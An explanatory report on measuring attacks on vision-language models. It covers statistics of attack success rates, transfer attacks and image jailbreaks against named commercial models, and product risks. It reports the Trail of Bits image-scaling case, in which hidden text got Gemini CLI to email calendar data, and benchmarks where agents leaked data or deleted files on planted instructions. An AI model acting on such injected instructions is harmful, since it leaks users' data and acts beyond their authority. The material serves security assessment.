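These results may not generalise to other models. All four models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and the researchers tested each one on images that it had been used to build. They tried only one outside model, GPT-4o, with a single upload that failed and that they did not log.

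The attack may also be weak. In the visual-invariance study, AnyAttack on its own succeeded in about 1% of trials on models where the best method reached 75% or more. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised images directly against LLaVA, made it output a chosen sentence in 99% of trials at the same budget. So 0.756% is not an estimate of how resistant VLMs are to injection. The result still shows that disturbance and delivery rates can differ by two orders of magnitude, and that a study reporting only one of them leaves out most of what an assessor needs.

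### How reliable is the judge?

A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses real successes and it counts failures as successes. If $\alpha$ is the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then on average

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But its errors are mostly missed successes on one system and mostly failed attacks counted as successes on the other, so the expected ASR is 46% on the first and 60% on the second. This has happened in practice with Claude 2.1, which had a harmless way of responding that two common judges often mistook for compliance.

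False positives distort the ASR most when successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 2% of failures as successes. The reported ASR would be about 2.9%, and over two thirds of the recorded successes would be false positives.

For VisInject, the researchers checked DeepSeek's grades against a second rater on 100 randomly sampled pairs, plus ten known injections for that scale. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

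$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for injection. For influence it was 0.50, or 0.64 if near misses earn partial credit. By convention, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. The paper calls the second rater a "human labeller", but it was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement between two models is some evidence that the grades are consistent, but models can share the same blind spots, so it doesn't show that people would agree.

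In this sample, DeepSeek missed two of the three close variants and two of the six thematic fragments. If it missed injections at the same rates throughout, the true number would be nearer 100 than 50, or about 1.5%. This correction is rough because it rests on nine cases, but even with it, injection is still much rarer than disturbance. DeepSeek produced no false positives in the sample, but this is weak evidence that the reported injections are real. Even if all 50 were spurious, we would expect fewer than one of them in a sample with about a hundred negatives.

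Using several judges at least shows which cases are doubtful. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 text conversations in which an attacking model had up to ten rounds to jailbreak one of three commercial models. Those same three models were the judges, and each scored every reply, including its own, from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). All three gave each of the four successful jailbreaks at least a 4. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the ASR. In a few other rounds, though, one judge alone would have given a different verdict from the panel's.

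### Confidence intervals for small tests

Four successes in 15 conversations is an ASR of 26.7%. Owiredu-Ashley gives no confidence interval and warns against treating the figure as a stable property of any model. Calculating one shows why. A suitable formula for small samples is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

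with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Putting in $\hat p = 4/15$ and $n = 15$ gives 0.314 ± 0.205, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 52%. One of the models fell in two of its five conversations and the other two in one each. The intervals for those results are 12 to 77% and 4 to 62%, which is no basis for ranking the models.

A test with no successes also has a confidence interval. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ failures in a row would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A hundred failed attempts therefore only show that the success rate is probably below 3%.

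These formulas assume independent trials, and tests on images often break that assumption. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked each model about eight altered historical photographs, five times each. For a result of 37.5%, 40 independent trials would give an interval of 24 to 53%. If the five answers about a photograph always agree, there are effectively only eight trials, and the interval widens to 14 to 69%. The 6,615 pairs in VisInject have the same problem, since they come from 147 altered pictures.

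An interval also doesn't show whether the test cases were typical. The visual-invariance study reports an average ASR of 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs of images, but 75.0% on the same models with 1,000 pairs. The 100 pairs were probably just easier, since two rival attacks also did about 10 points better on them. The researchers had tuned their own attack on sets of 100 pairs, which tends to inflate the result on the smaller test, but that would not explain the rivals' higher scores.

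### Success over repeated tries

The earlier estimate of an 80% chance of success over a hundred attempts comes from a simple formula. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 100, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With the 392 tries in the jailbreak comparison above, it is 98%. An ASR of 1% can therefore be alarming if an attacker can easily make many tries and nobody notices the failures. Even a test with a hundred failures and no successes is consistent with a rate of 3%, at which at least one of a hundred more tries would succeed about 95% of the time.

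Real tries are rarely independent, and how much that matters depends on how unevenly the successes are spread over the cases. Consider three situations in which the average success rate is 1% and the attacker tries the same case 100 times:

- Every case has a 1% chance per try. The attacker succeeds 63% of the time.
- Half the cases have a 2% chance and the other half can't succeed. The attacker succeeds 43% of the time.
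- One case in a hundred always works and the rest never do. The attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and retrying is pointless.

Variation between cases always makes the result lower than the formula gives for the average rate. An attacker who can switch to a new case after every failure, rather than being stuck with one picture, still gets 63%. When a model always gives the same answer to the same input, as in VisInject, a try counts as new only if the picture or the question changes.

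Chouldechova and colleagues studied this variation in Llama 2, an old open text model. When they increased the randomness of its answers, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range. But many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, so the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose. In another test, they repeated harmful requests 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is approximate because the judges differed, but it suggests that part of the 88% came from repeated tries.

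The ADVERSA conversations show that the formula can greatly overestimate an attack's success rate. The attack succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. If every round had the same independent chance of success, that result would imply about 14% per round, and the attack should have succeeded in about 79% of conversations within ten rounds. The actual figure stayed at 27%. Rounds in one conversation share a history, and a model that has refused twice may well be more likely to refuse again, so starting new conversations would probably have produced more successes than continuing the old ones.

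### Lower bounds, averages and worst cases

Researchers usually run a fixed set of attacks, and the best attacker may have something better. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set they tried and $\alpha_a$ is the true success probability of attack $a$, the worst-case probability $\alpha^*$ satisfies

$$\alpha^* \ge \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \alpha_a$$

The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve in the same setting, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. The bound can be very loose. Someone who tested those six commercial models with AnyAttack alone would have found an ASR of 0.6% and might have thought them safe, but another method reached 75.0% on the same pictures. An attacker who adapts to a particular system's defences may do better still. Faults in the attacking tools also loosen the bound. In ADVERSA, the attacking model refused to write an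 attack in three rounds, all against the same target, which made that target look slightly more robust than it was.

A lower bound on the worst case says little about the typical case, since many real attackers will use something cruder than the best method. Assessors therefore need to know which of three questions a rate answers:

- An average rate estimates how often the attack works over a whole mix of pictures, questions and models. It helps in comparing attacks, but the mix is the researchers' and may resemble no actual product.
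- A worst-case rate estimates what the attacker gets by choosing the most favourable combination. It suits decisions where one success is enough to do serious damage.
- A per-scenario rate covers only the pictures and questions that a given deployment handles. It is usually the most relevant to a deployer and rests on the fewest trials.

VisInject illustrates all three. The average rate for any trace of injected content was 0.756%. For a service that reads bills, the closest scenario is the scanned bill, at 1.4%, while the screenshot of a chat window had no hits. The worst case is the picture that made Qwen2.5-VL-3B output the web address. Because the researchers switched off randomness in the models' answers, that picture should work every time someone puts the same question to the same model with the same settings. An attacker with a copy of the model could find it in advance and publish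 only that picture, so the average of 0.03% would not reflect the victims' risk.

### What to ask of a reported rate

Before using any ASR, an assessor should be able to answer at least these questions:

- What exactly counted as a success, and what do a few responses that barely passed look like?
- How many distinct images, prompts and trials were there, how many succeeded, and what is the confidence interval?
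- How many attempts did each case get, and was one success enough?
- What is the rate on clean images, and on images with random noise of the same strength?
- Who or what was the judge, and how often did it err in each direction when people checked it, separately for each model?
- What access did the attacker have, what was the perturbation budget, and had the tested models helped to build the images?
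- Did the researchers choose the images and targets at random or by hand, and did they tune the attack on the cases that they report?
- What are the rates for each model and scenario, including the highest?
- Which version of the model did they test, with what instructions and image processing, and how close is that to the product under assessment?

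## Which commercial and open models are exposed?

Recent transfer studies have found no VLM, commercial or open, that resists misperception attacks. The best attacks made commercial models describe the attacker's chosen picture in 55.7 to 92.5% of trials, without access to the weights. Jailbreaks made of pixel noise have mostly failed to transfer, with one recent exception, but jailbreaks that draw the request into the picture as text or a diagram often transfer. Open-weight models are exposed to all these attacks and to those that require the weights.

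### How to test a closed model

To compare closed models, a tester builds one set of images on public surrogates, sends it to each model's API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the model), and asks the same question every time. Every model must get the same images because some pairs of source and target are much easier than others.

The tester should also record each model's exact name, the settings and the date. Published studies sometimes leave out such details. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives results for "Claude-4.6" and "Gemini-3.1". Claude 4.6 comes in Sonnet and Opus versions, and Gemini 3.1 in Pro and Flash-Lite versions, so those labels don't show which models were tested.

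Finally, the tester should send the unaltered originals to see how often the model gets them wrong. Even then, an API test doesn't cover the consumer app, which may process images differently.

### Misperception attacks on named models

The newest results come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which tested five recent commercial models in August 2026. The study paired each of 1,000 photographs from a 2017 research competition with a random target picture from MSCOCO, a standard image collection. It built the altered images on five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, a small open VLM called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The budget was 16/255, and an attack succeeded if the caption similarity (described earlier) was at least 0.5.

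The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, of the new attack and the two strongest competing attacks. The five models from August are the last three GPT models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 1,000 pairs per model, the sampling error is about ±3 percentage points.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
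| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The five August models average 66.7%, but three of them are versions of GPT-5.6. If each company counted equally, the average would be about 72%.

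The order of the models in the table depends on the attack, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of companies. M-Attack, an older method, succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (42.5% against 30.9%), but MPCAttack succeeded more often on Gemini. A likely reason is that a given set of surrogates resembles some companies' encoders more than others'. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't disclose their architectures.

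Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs, with the same five surrogates, the same budget and almost the same success criterion (a similarity above 0.5). Their attack succeeded in 92.5% of trials on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 81.3% on "Gemini-2.5", 70.2% on "Gemini-3.1", 69.2% on "Claude-4.6" and 76.5% on "Claude-4.7".

Both studies reran the same four attacks on GPT-5.4: M-Attack, M-Attack-v2, MPCAttack and FOA. For each attack, the two results are within about 2 points of each other. This is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the rates would hold elsewhere, because the studies share a co-author, Xiaojun Jia, and draw their images from the same two collections.

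The two new attacks improve transfer in similar ways, by making the image depend less on the quirks of its surrogates. The visual-invariance attack varies the brightness and colour balance of the picture during optimisation. Without this step, its average over six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Wang's attack starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages. It also matches features from the middle layers of the surrogates, and chooses the layers that would push the pixels in much the same direction as the final output does. Without the middle-layer step, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. (Both tests used only 100 pairs, which in these studies gave higher rates than the full set.)

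An untargeted attack aims for any wrong description rather than a specific one. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted attacks using three CLIP models as surrogates. They succeeded in 80.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. They report a budget of 8/255, but this is an average over the image. Their method concentrates the change on the regions a caption would mention, so single pixels there can change by more. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because the goal, budget and judge were different.

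### Do image jailbreaks transfer?

Early evidence suggested that image jailbreaks don't transfer between VLMs. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that jailbreaks optimised on open VLMs had little or no effect on other VLMs, with partial exceptions for near-copies, such as different training checkpoints of one model. Gupta and colleagues later traced the poor transfer to differences between the models' internal representations.

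In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) tested ready-made images from an earlier jailbreak called BAP on two open models, using a standard set of 5,040 queries. The images succeeded 45.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but only 1.7% on Qwen-VL, so their success seems to depend heavily on the model.

The researchers' own images, optimised on Qwen-VL alone, succeeded in 52.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5. An older attack stayed below 12% on the same three models, so they weren't just answering every request. All three models are now old, so the result needs repeating on current ones, and the researchers list attacks without access to the weights as future work. Until the result is repeated, it is reason enough not to assume that a closed model is safe from optimised jailbreak images.

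Jailbreaks with readable content in the picture have a much better record. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, generated 47,524 jailbreaks on six open VLMs and replayed 1,100 of each type on six commercial ones. Three of the five types (MML, FC-Attack and CS-DJ) put harmful text into the picture, FC-Attack in the form of a flowchart. IDEATOR works through a conversation of several turns, and BAP pairs an altered image with an adversarial text prompt. An automated classifier judged whether the answers were harmful, and an empty reply counted as a failed attack. The success rates, in per cent, were:

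| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 15.9 | 49.1 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| IDEATOR | 30.5 | 37.8 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| MML | 76.0 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 43.4 |
| FC-Attack | 61.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 37.0 |
| CS-DJ | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 66.2 |

CS-DJ worked at least 66% of the time on every model. That fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation that all these models have learned to read text and diagrams, so an attack that uses text and diagrams doesn't have to match one model's internal representations.

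These rates are probably higher than those of an arbitrary jailbreak, because after a first round of tests the researchers generated most further attacks on the open models whose jailbreaks had transferred best. Every picture came with a text prompt, so the rates don't show how much the picture contributed. Gallivanone and colleagues report that the classifier often flagged harmful passages inside long, otherwise harmless answers, and they recommend using the results only for relative comparisons.

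The Claude models returned empty replies much more often than the others, most likely because of content filters. The results in the table therefore reflect both the model and its filter, and a provider could change the filter without renaming the model.

### Encoders that several models share

Many open VLMs reuse a public vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses CLIP ViT-L/14. An attacker who knows which encoder a model uses can optimise an image against it, and the image might also work on every other VLM that uses that encoder.

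Zhang, Bai and colleagues divide transfer into two steps. The altered image must change the features that the victim's encoder produces, and that change must then alter the language model's answer. If the attacker's encoder is identical to the victim's, the first step is nearly guaranteed but the second isn't.

To study the second step, they compared the parts of an image that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14 with those that mattered most to LLaVA. They took the top 20% of patches for each, called here $A$ and $B$, and calculated the overlap:

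$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 0.112, almost the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections of 20% of the patches, which would share about 4% of all patches and together cover about 36%. On this measure, the encoder alone was practically no help in predicting what LLaVA would use in its answer. Regions that matched a caption of the image predicted it better, with an overlap of 0.223, so the attack concentrates on them.

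Attacks still seem to work better when the target model shares the surrogate's encoder. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, their attack succeeded in 55.4% of trials on LLaVA, which shares that encoder, against 41.2% on InternVL3 and 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, which don't. Six of the eight attacks they compared did better on LLaVA than on either of the other models. But LLaVA is the only one of the three with a shared encoder, and it might simply be less robust.

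*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack on a large pool of CLIP models and found a much larger gap between encoders and complete systems. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time against four other CLIP encoders classifying images, but only about 19% of the time on image captioning. The tasks differ, so transfer from encoders to complete systems may explain only part of the gap.

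For jailbreaks, a shared encoder may not help at all. Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer was no better between VLMs with matching encoders.

Estimating exposure would require knowing how many products run each encoder. Download counts from model-hosting sites don't measure this, because automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company might download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Many copies will also never process an image from a stranger. At most, the counts can help a tester choose which encoders to try first.

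### What changes when the weights are public

An attacker who has a model's weights can use its internals to attack it directly, without relying on transfer from another model. Li and colleagues found that ordinary jailbreak optimisation on open VLMs partly works against itself. In 20% of steps, making the harmful answer more likely strongly conflicted with reducing the model's attention to the start of the conversation, which contains its instructions and formatting. They added one term to the optimisation to penalise this attention and another to reward attention to the image. At a perturbation budget of 32/255, the average success rate on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 60.4% to 80.9%. On Qwen-VL, the attack reached 94.4% on one standard set of requests, compared with 68.8% for an older method. Computing these terms requires access to the model's internals, so attackers without that access can't do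 it for a closed model.

Transfer attacks also tend to do better on open models. The visual-invariance attack averaged 86.3% on six open models and 75.0% on the six older commercial ones. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of surrogates, since the surrogate InternVL3-1B belongs to the same family as two of the open targets. Results for individual open and commercial models also overlap, with the attack reaching about 82% on both tested sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and much the same on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

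Open weights also let an attacker test images privately, so the product's operator sees none of the failed attempts. A transfer attack on a closed model can also be prepared mostly offline. Wang and colleagues took 109 seconds to make each image on their own hardware, without contacting the target. But to confirm that an image works, the attacker has to send it to the provider, who may log it.

Companies often fine-tune open VLMs. If the changes are small, an adversarial image built to attack the original model will probably work on many of its fine-tuned versions too. There is little direct evidence for this, mainly the partial transfer between checkpoints that Schaeffer and colleagues found. An assessor can find out whether a particular product is exposed by testing it with images built to attack the original model.

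A provider that hosts a closed model can change it or add a filter for all its customers at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies on other people's servers, so an attack may keep working on old copies for years. However, whoever runs an open model knows which version it is and can carry out the white-box attacks themselves, and the results stay valid until they change the system. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider or on transfer tests.

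Open models are therefore more exposed to an attacker who targets a particular product. The difference is much smaller when someone posts an image online to fool whichever model processes it.

### Are newer or larger models safer?

Newer models aren't consistently safer. In the visual-invariance study, which tested every version on the same pairs, all three attacks succeeded less often on each GPT-5.6 model than on GPT-5.5, and less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8. But all three succeeded slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash, and more often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. The researchers had tuned the new attack on the six older models, which may have raised its success rates on them. That can't fully explain the lower rates on GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, since the two rival attacks also succeeded less often on those models.

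Over a longer period, GPT models have become harder to trick into describing a picture chosen by the attacker. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack under their own criterion, it succeeded in 68.1% of trials on GPT-4o and 23.0% on GPT-5.4. GPT models have shown no such improvement against untargeted attacks. In tests by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, three of four attacks did better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and the fourth did about equally well.

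Attacks are improving too, and recently by more than the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 28.5% with M-Attack, about 45% with MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2, and 69.6% with the newest method. The newest method also succeeded more often on GPT-5.6 Sol (61.4%) than MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 did on the older GPT-5.5. A test that uses only last year's attacks can therefore make a new model look safer even when a current attacker would succeed more often than before.

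How exposed a model is to jailbreaks depends on the type of attack. In the PHANTOM results, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all five types. Gallivanone and colleagues point out that the GPT models rarely return empty replies, which leaves more text for the classifier to flag. Claude Opus 4.7 was much easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.6 with BAP and IDEATOR, but much harder with MML. These large changes don't show in the average over the five types, which is between 43 and 45% for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8.

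The MML comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 isn't strictly like for like. According to the paper, every model received the same subset of attacks, with 20 for each subcategory of harm. A category of 100 attacks can only produce whole percentages, but GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have MML figures such as 73.45% in a category of that size. Their MML results must therefore come from a different sample. The difference in samples probably can't explain the drop from 56.2% to 2.8% between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but it makes the exact size of the drop unreliable.

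The clearest evidence on size comes from Qwen2.5-VL, which both transfer studies tested at 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The attack success rates were 82.1% for the smaller model and 82.3% for the larger in the visual-invariance study, and 86.0% and 85.9% in Wang's. Size made almost no difference, perhaps because the attack works on the encoder while most of the extra parameters are in the language model. These results cover only one model family and don't cover jailbreaks. Commercial product tiers are not a measure of size, so comparing them can't settle the question.

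Any finding about exposure applies only to one model version, one attack and one date. Testers can keep it current by storing the test images, rerunning them whenever the model changes, and adding the strongest new attack each time. New attacks are needed because a developer may have fixed only the attacks that are already public. For instance, Opus 4.7 resisted almost all the MML jailbreaks, but 63.5% of the flowchart attacks succeeded against it.

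## When does a weakness in the model cause harm in a product?

The same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and the risk can depend even on what the user asks for. In *VPI-BENCH*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) planted an email with malicious instructions in the inbox of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of trials when the user had asked it to reply to the ordinary emails, but in 16.7% when the user had asked only for a summary. According to the researchers, replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the planted instruction looked like part of the user's request.

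### What to inventory in a product

Seven features largely determine what an image attack can achieve. The table compares two imaginary products built on the same model: an app that captions its owner's private photos and a browser agent that carries out tasks for its user.

| Feature | Photo app | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply images | The owner | Anyone whose page, advert or message the agent opens |
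| Preprocessing | Shrinks each photo | Takes screenshots and shrinks them |
| What the user sees | The photo next to its caption | Often only the final result |
| Data within reach | The photo | Every account the user is signed in to |
| Tools | None | Clicking, typing, sending messages |
| Approval settings | Nothing to approve | May act without asking |
| Use of the output | The owner reads it | The agent acts on it |

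The worst likely result in the photo app is a silly caption, but the same weakness in the browser agent could let a stranger send messages from the user's account.

The features matter most in combination. To steal data, for example, an attacker needs a model that can both access private data and send it out. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a hidden instruction may get a coding assistant to run commands that steal passwords. Browser agents can often access private data and send it out from the start. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes a warning from the browser company Brave that just summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal users' money or private data if they are signed in to their bank or email.

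The user may not see the same content that the model receives, which makes it easy to misjudge what the user sees. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes this problem for text on GitHub. GitHub's web page hides some parts of a post that an agent receives in full, so a project's maintainer can miss text that their agent reads. Image preprocessing can also make the model's input differ from the image the user sees.

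Approval settings need a close look too. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as low to medium risk, partly because users can see commands before they run. But a confirmation box only helps if it describes the action correctly. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), the security firm Wiz got six coding assistants to write to sensitive files through harmless-looking shortcuts. Claude Code's box showed only the harmless file, although the model's reasoning had already identified the real target. Anthropic says that current versions warn about such shortcuts. Windsurf wrote the file before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared, and Augment showed no box at all. None of these attacks used an image, but an instruction from an image would go through the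 same approval process. An assessor should therefore record what each box shows and when it appears.

The last row of the table is about how far a mistake spreads. A wrong product description is a bigger problem when a marketplace publishes it than when one shopper reads it, and bigger still when a purchasing system uses it to place orders.

### The image-scaling case

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, is the best-known demonstration that preprocessing can help the attacker. The firm's researchers made pictures that look harmless at full size but show readable instructions after a product shrinks them.

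This is possible because shrinking replaces a group of pixels with a single one, and the pixels in the group don't count equally. The new brightness $y$ is a weighted sum of the old ones:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel from each block, so when it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, 15 of every 16 pixels have no effect. Bicubic interpolation, a smoother method, uses 16 pixels. For the same reduction, the version in OpenCV, a widely used image library, gives the four central pixels of each block a weight of about 0.35 each, while the weights of the other twelve add up to about −0.41. Brightening only those four pixels by 50 steps therefore raises the result by about 70 steps, although the average brightness of the block rises by 12.5.

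The Trail of Bits attack on bicubic shrinking hides text in a picture with large dark areas. It changes the background pixels that most affect the shrunken version. When the product shrinks the picture, the background turns red while the letters stay nearly black. At full size, the contrast is much weaker and the text is hard to notice.

An attacker has to know how a product shrinks images, because nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation each require a different attack image. Image libraries also differ in how they smooth and align pixels, even when they use the same method. The researchers worked out each product's method with test images of checkerboards, concentric circles, parallel bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns. Each method leaves characteristic flaws in these patterns, such as blurring, false ripples next to edges or colour shifts, which were usually enough to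 identify both the method and the library.

The attack worked on six systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for developers
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for building on its models
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, which the researchers reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio kept showing the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the text that the model received. The post shows that the attack can work on these systems but not how reliably, because it gives no success rates or numbers of attempts.

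The data theft happened on Gemini CLI, which the researchers had connected to Zapier, a service that lets software operate other apps. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. The user uploaded the prepared picture and saw no preview of the shrunken version. The hidden text then got the model to use Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker, without anyone having to confirm anything.

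Gemini CLI sent the email without asking the user because the researchers used the default configuration for Zapier's MCP server. That configuration contains the line `trust=True`, which makes Gemini CLI approve every call to Zapier's tools automatically. Without that line, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have refused the email. The theft also required the user to upload the attacker's picture and to have given Zapier access to the calendar. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that at least six systems have a weakness that lets hidden text reach the model, but it shows harm only for Gemini CLI, which can leak a calendar when someone has set it up this way.

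Later accounts can omit that condition. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports the calendar demonstration without mentioning Zapier or the approval setting, so readers could easily conclude that Gemini CLI was unsafe by default.

Google told The Register, a technology news site, that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in Gemini CLI's default configuration, because the user must first override that default and declare trust. It added that it would warn users more explicitly when they switch the safeguard off. Google's answer is compatible with the Trail of Bits account, which is about the defaults of Zapier's configuration rather than those of Gemini CLI. But the risk remains, because a user who copies a recommended configuration may not realise that it turns off a safeguard.

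### Wrong clicks and completed tasks

An agent that clicks the wrong button hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. A harmful task often takes several steps, such as finding a file, reading it and uploading it somewhere, and the agent can fail at any of them. VPI-Bench, the test set behind the email example above, follows the whole sequence and reports two rates:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{N_{\text{attempted}}}{N}, \qquad \text{SR} = \frac{N_{\text{successful}}}{N}$$

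The attempted rate (AR) is the share of cases in which the agent starts on the attacker's task, and the success rate (SR) is the share in which it finishes it.

The 306 cases are set on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user asks for something harmless, and the agent comes across the attacker's instructions in a pop-up, a chat message or an email. The instructions might tell it to find bank details in a file and copy them into a form. In 54.9% of cases, the attacker wants the agent both to leak private data and to make an unauthorized change, such as deleting a file. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time on whether it completed it.

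Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The computer-use agents, built on Anthropic's framework, could open files and run commands on the whole machine. The browser-use agents, built on an open-source framework, could only operate a browser. The table gives the attempted rate and then the success rate, in per cent, for four of the eight agents.

| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | GPT-5, browser |
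|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 84.2 |
| BBC News | 1.1 / 0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messenger | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
| Email | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

The paper's headline success rates, up to 51% for computer-use agents and up to 100% for browser-use agents, are the highest on any platform and rest on few cases. Judging from the percentages, the 51% comes from only 13 Messenger cases, which the researchers ran three times each. If the three runs of a case always agreed, the true rate could be anywhere from 27 to 75%. The 100% comes from 19 Amazon cases, so the true rate could be as low as 83%.

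On Amazon, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 31.7% of the attacker's tasks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser-use agent. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the defences that Anthropic builds into its framework, and these may well have helped. But the two agents faced different cases, since only one could reach the local machine, and on Messenger the computer-use agent completed the larger share of the attacker's tasks (46.2% against 16.7%). The results show that the product around a model matters a great deal, but they don't show which part of the product made the difference.

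The browser-use figures are also weaker evidence about images than they appear. The attacker's text was in the page's HTML as well as on the screen, and these agents could read both, so some of their failures may be ordinary text injection.

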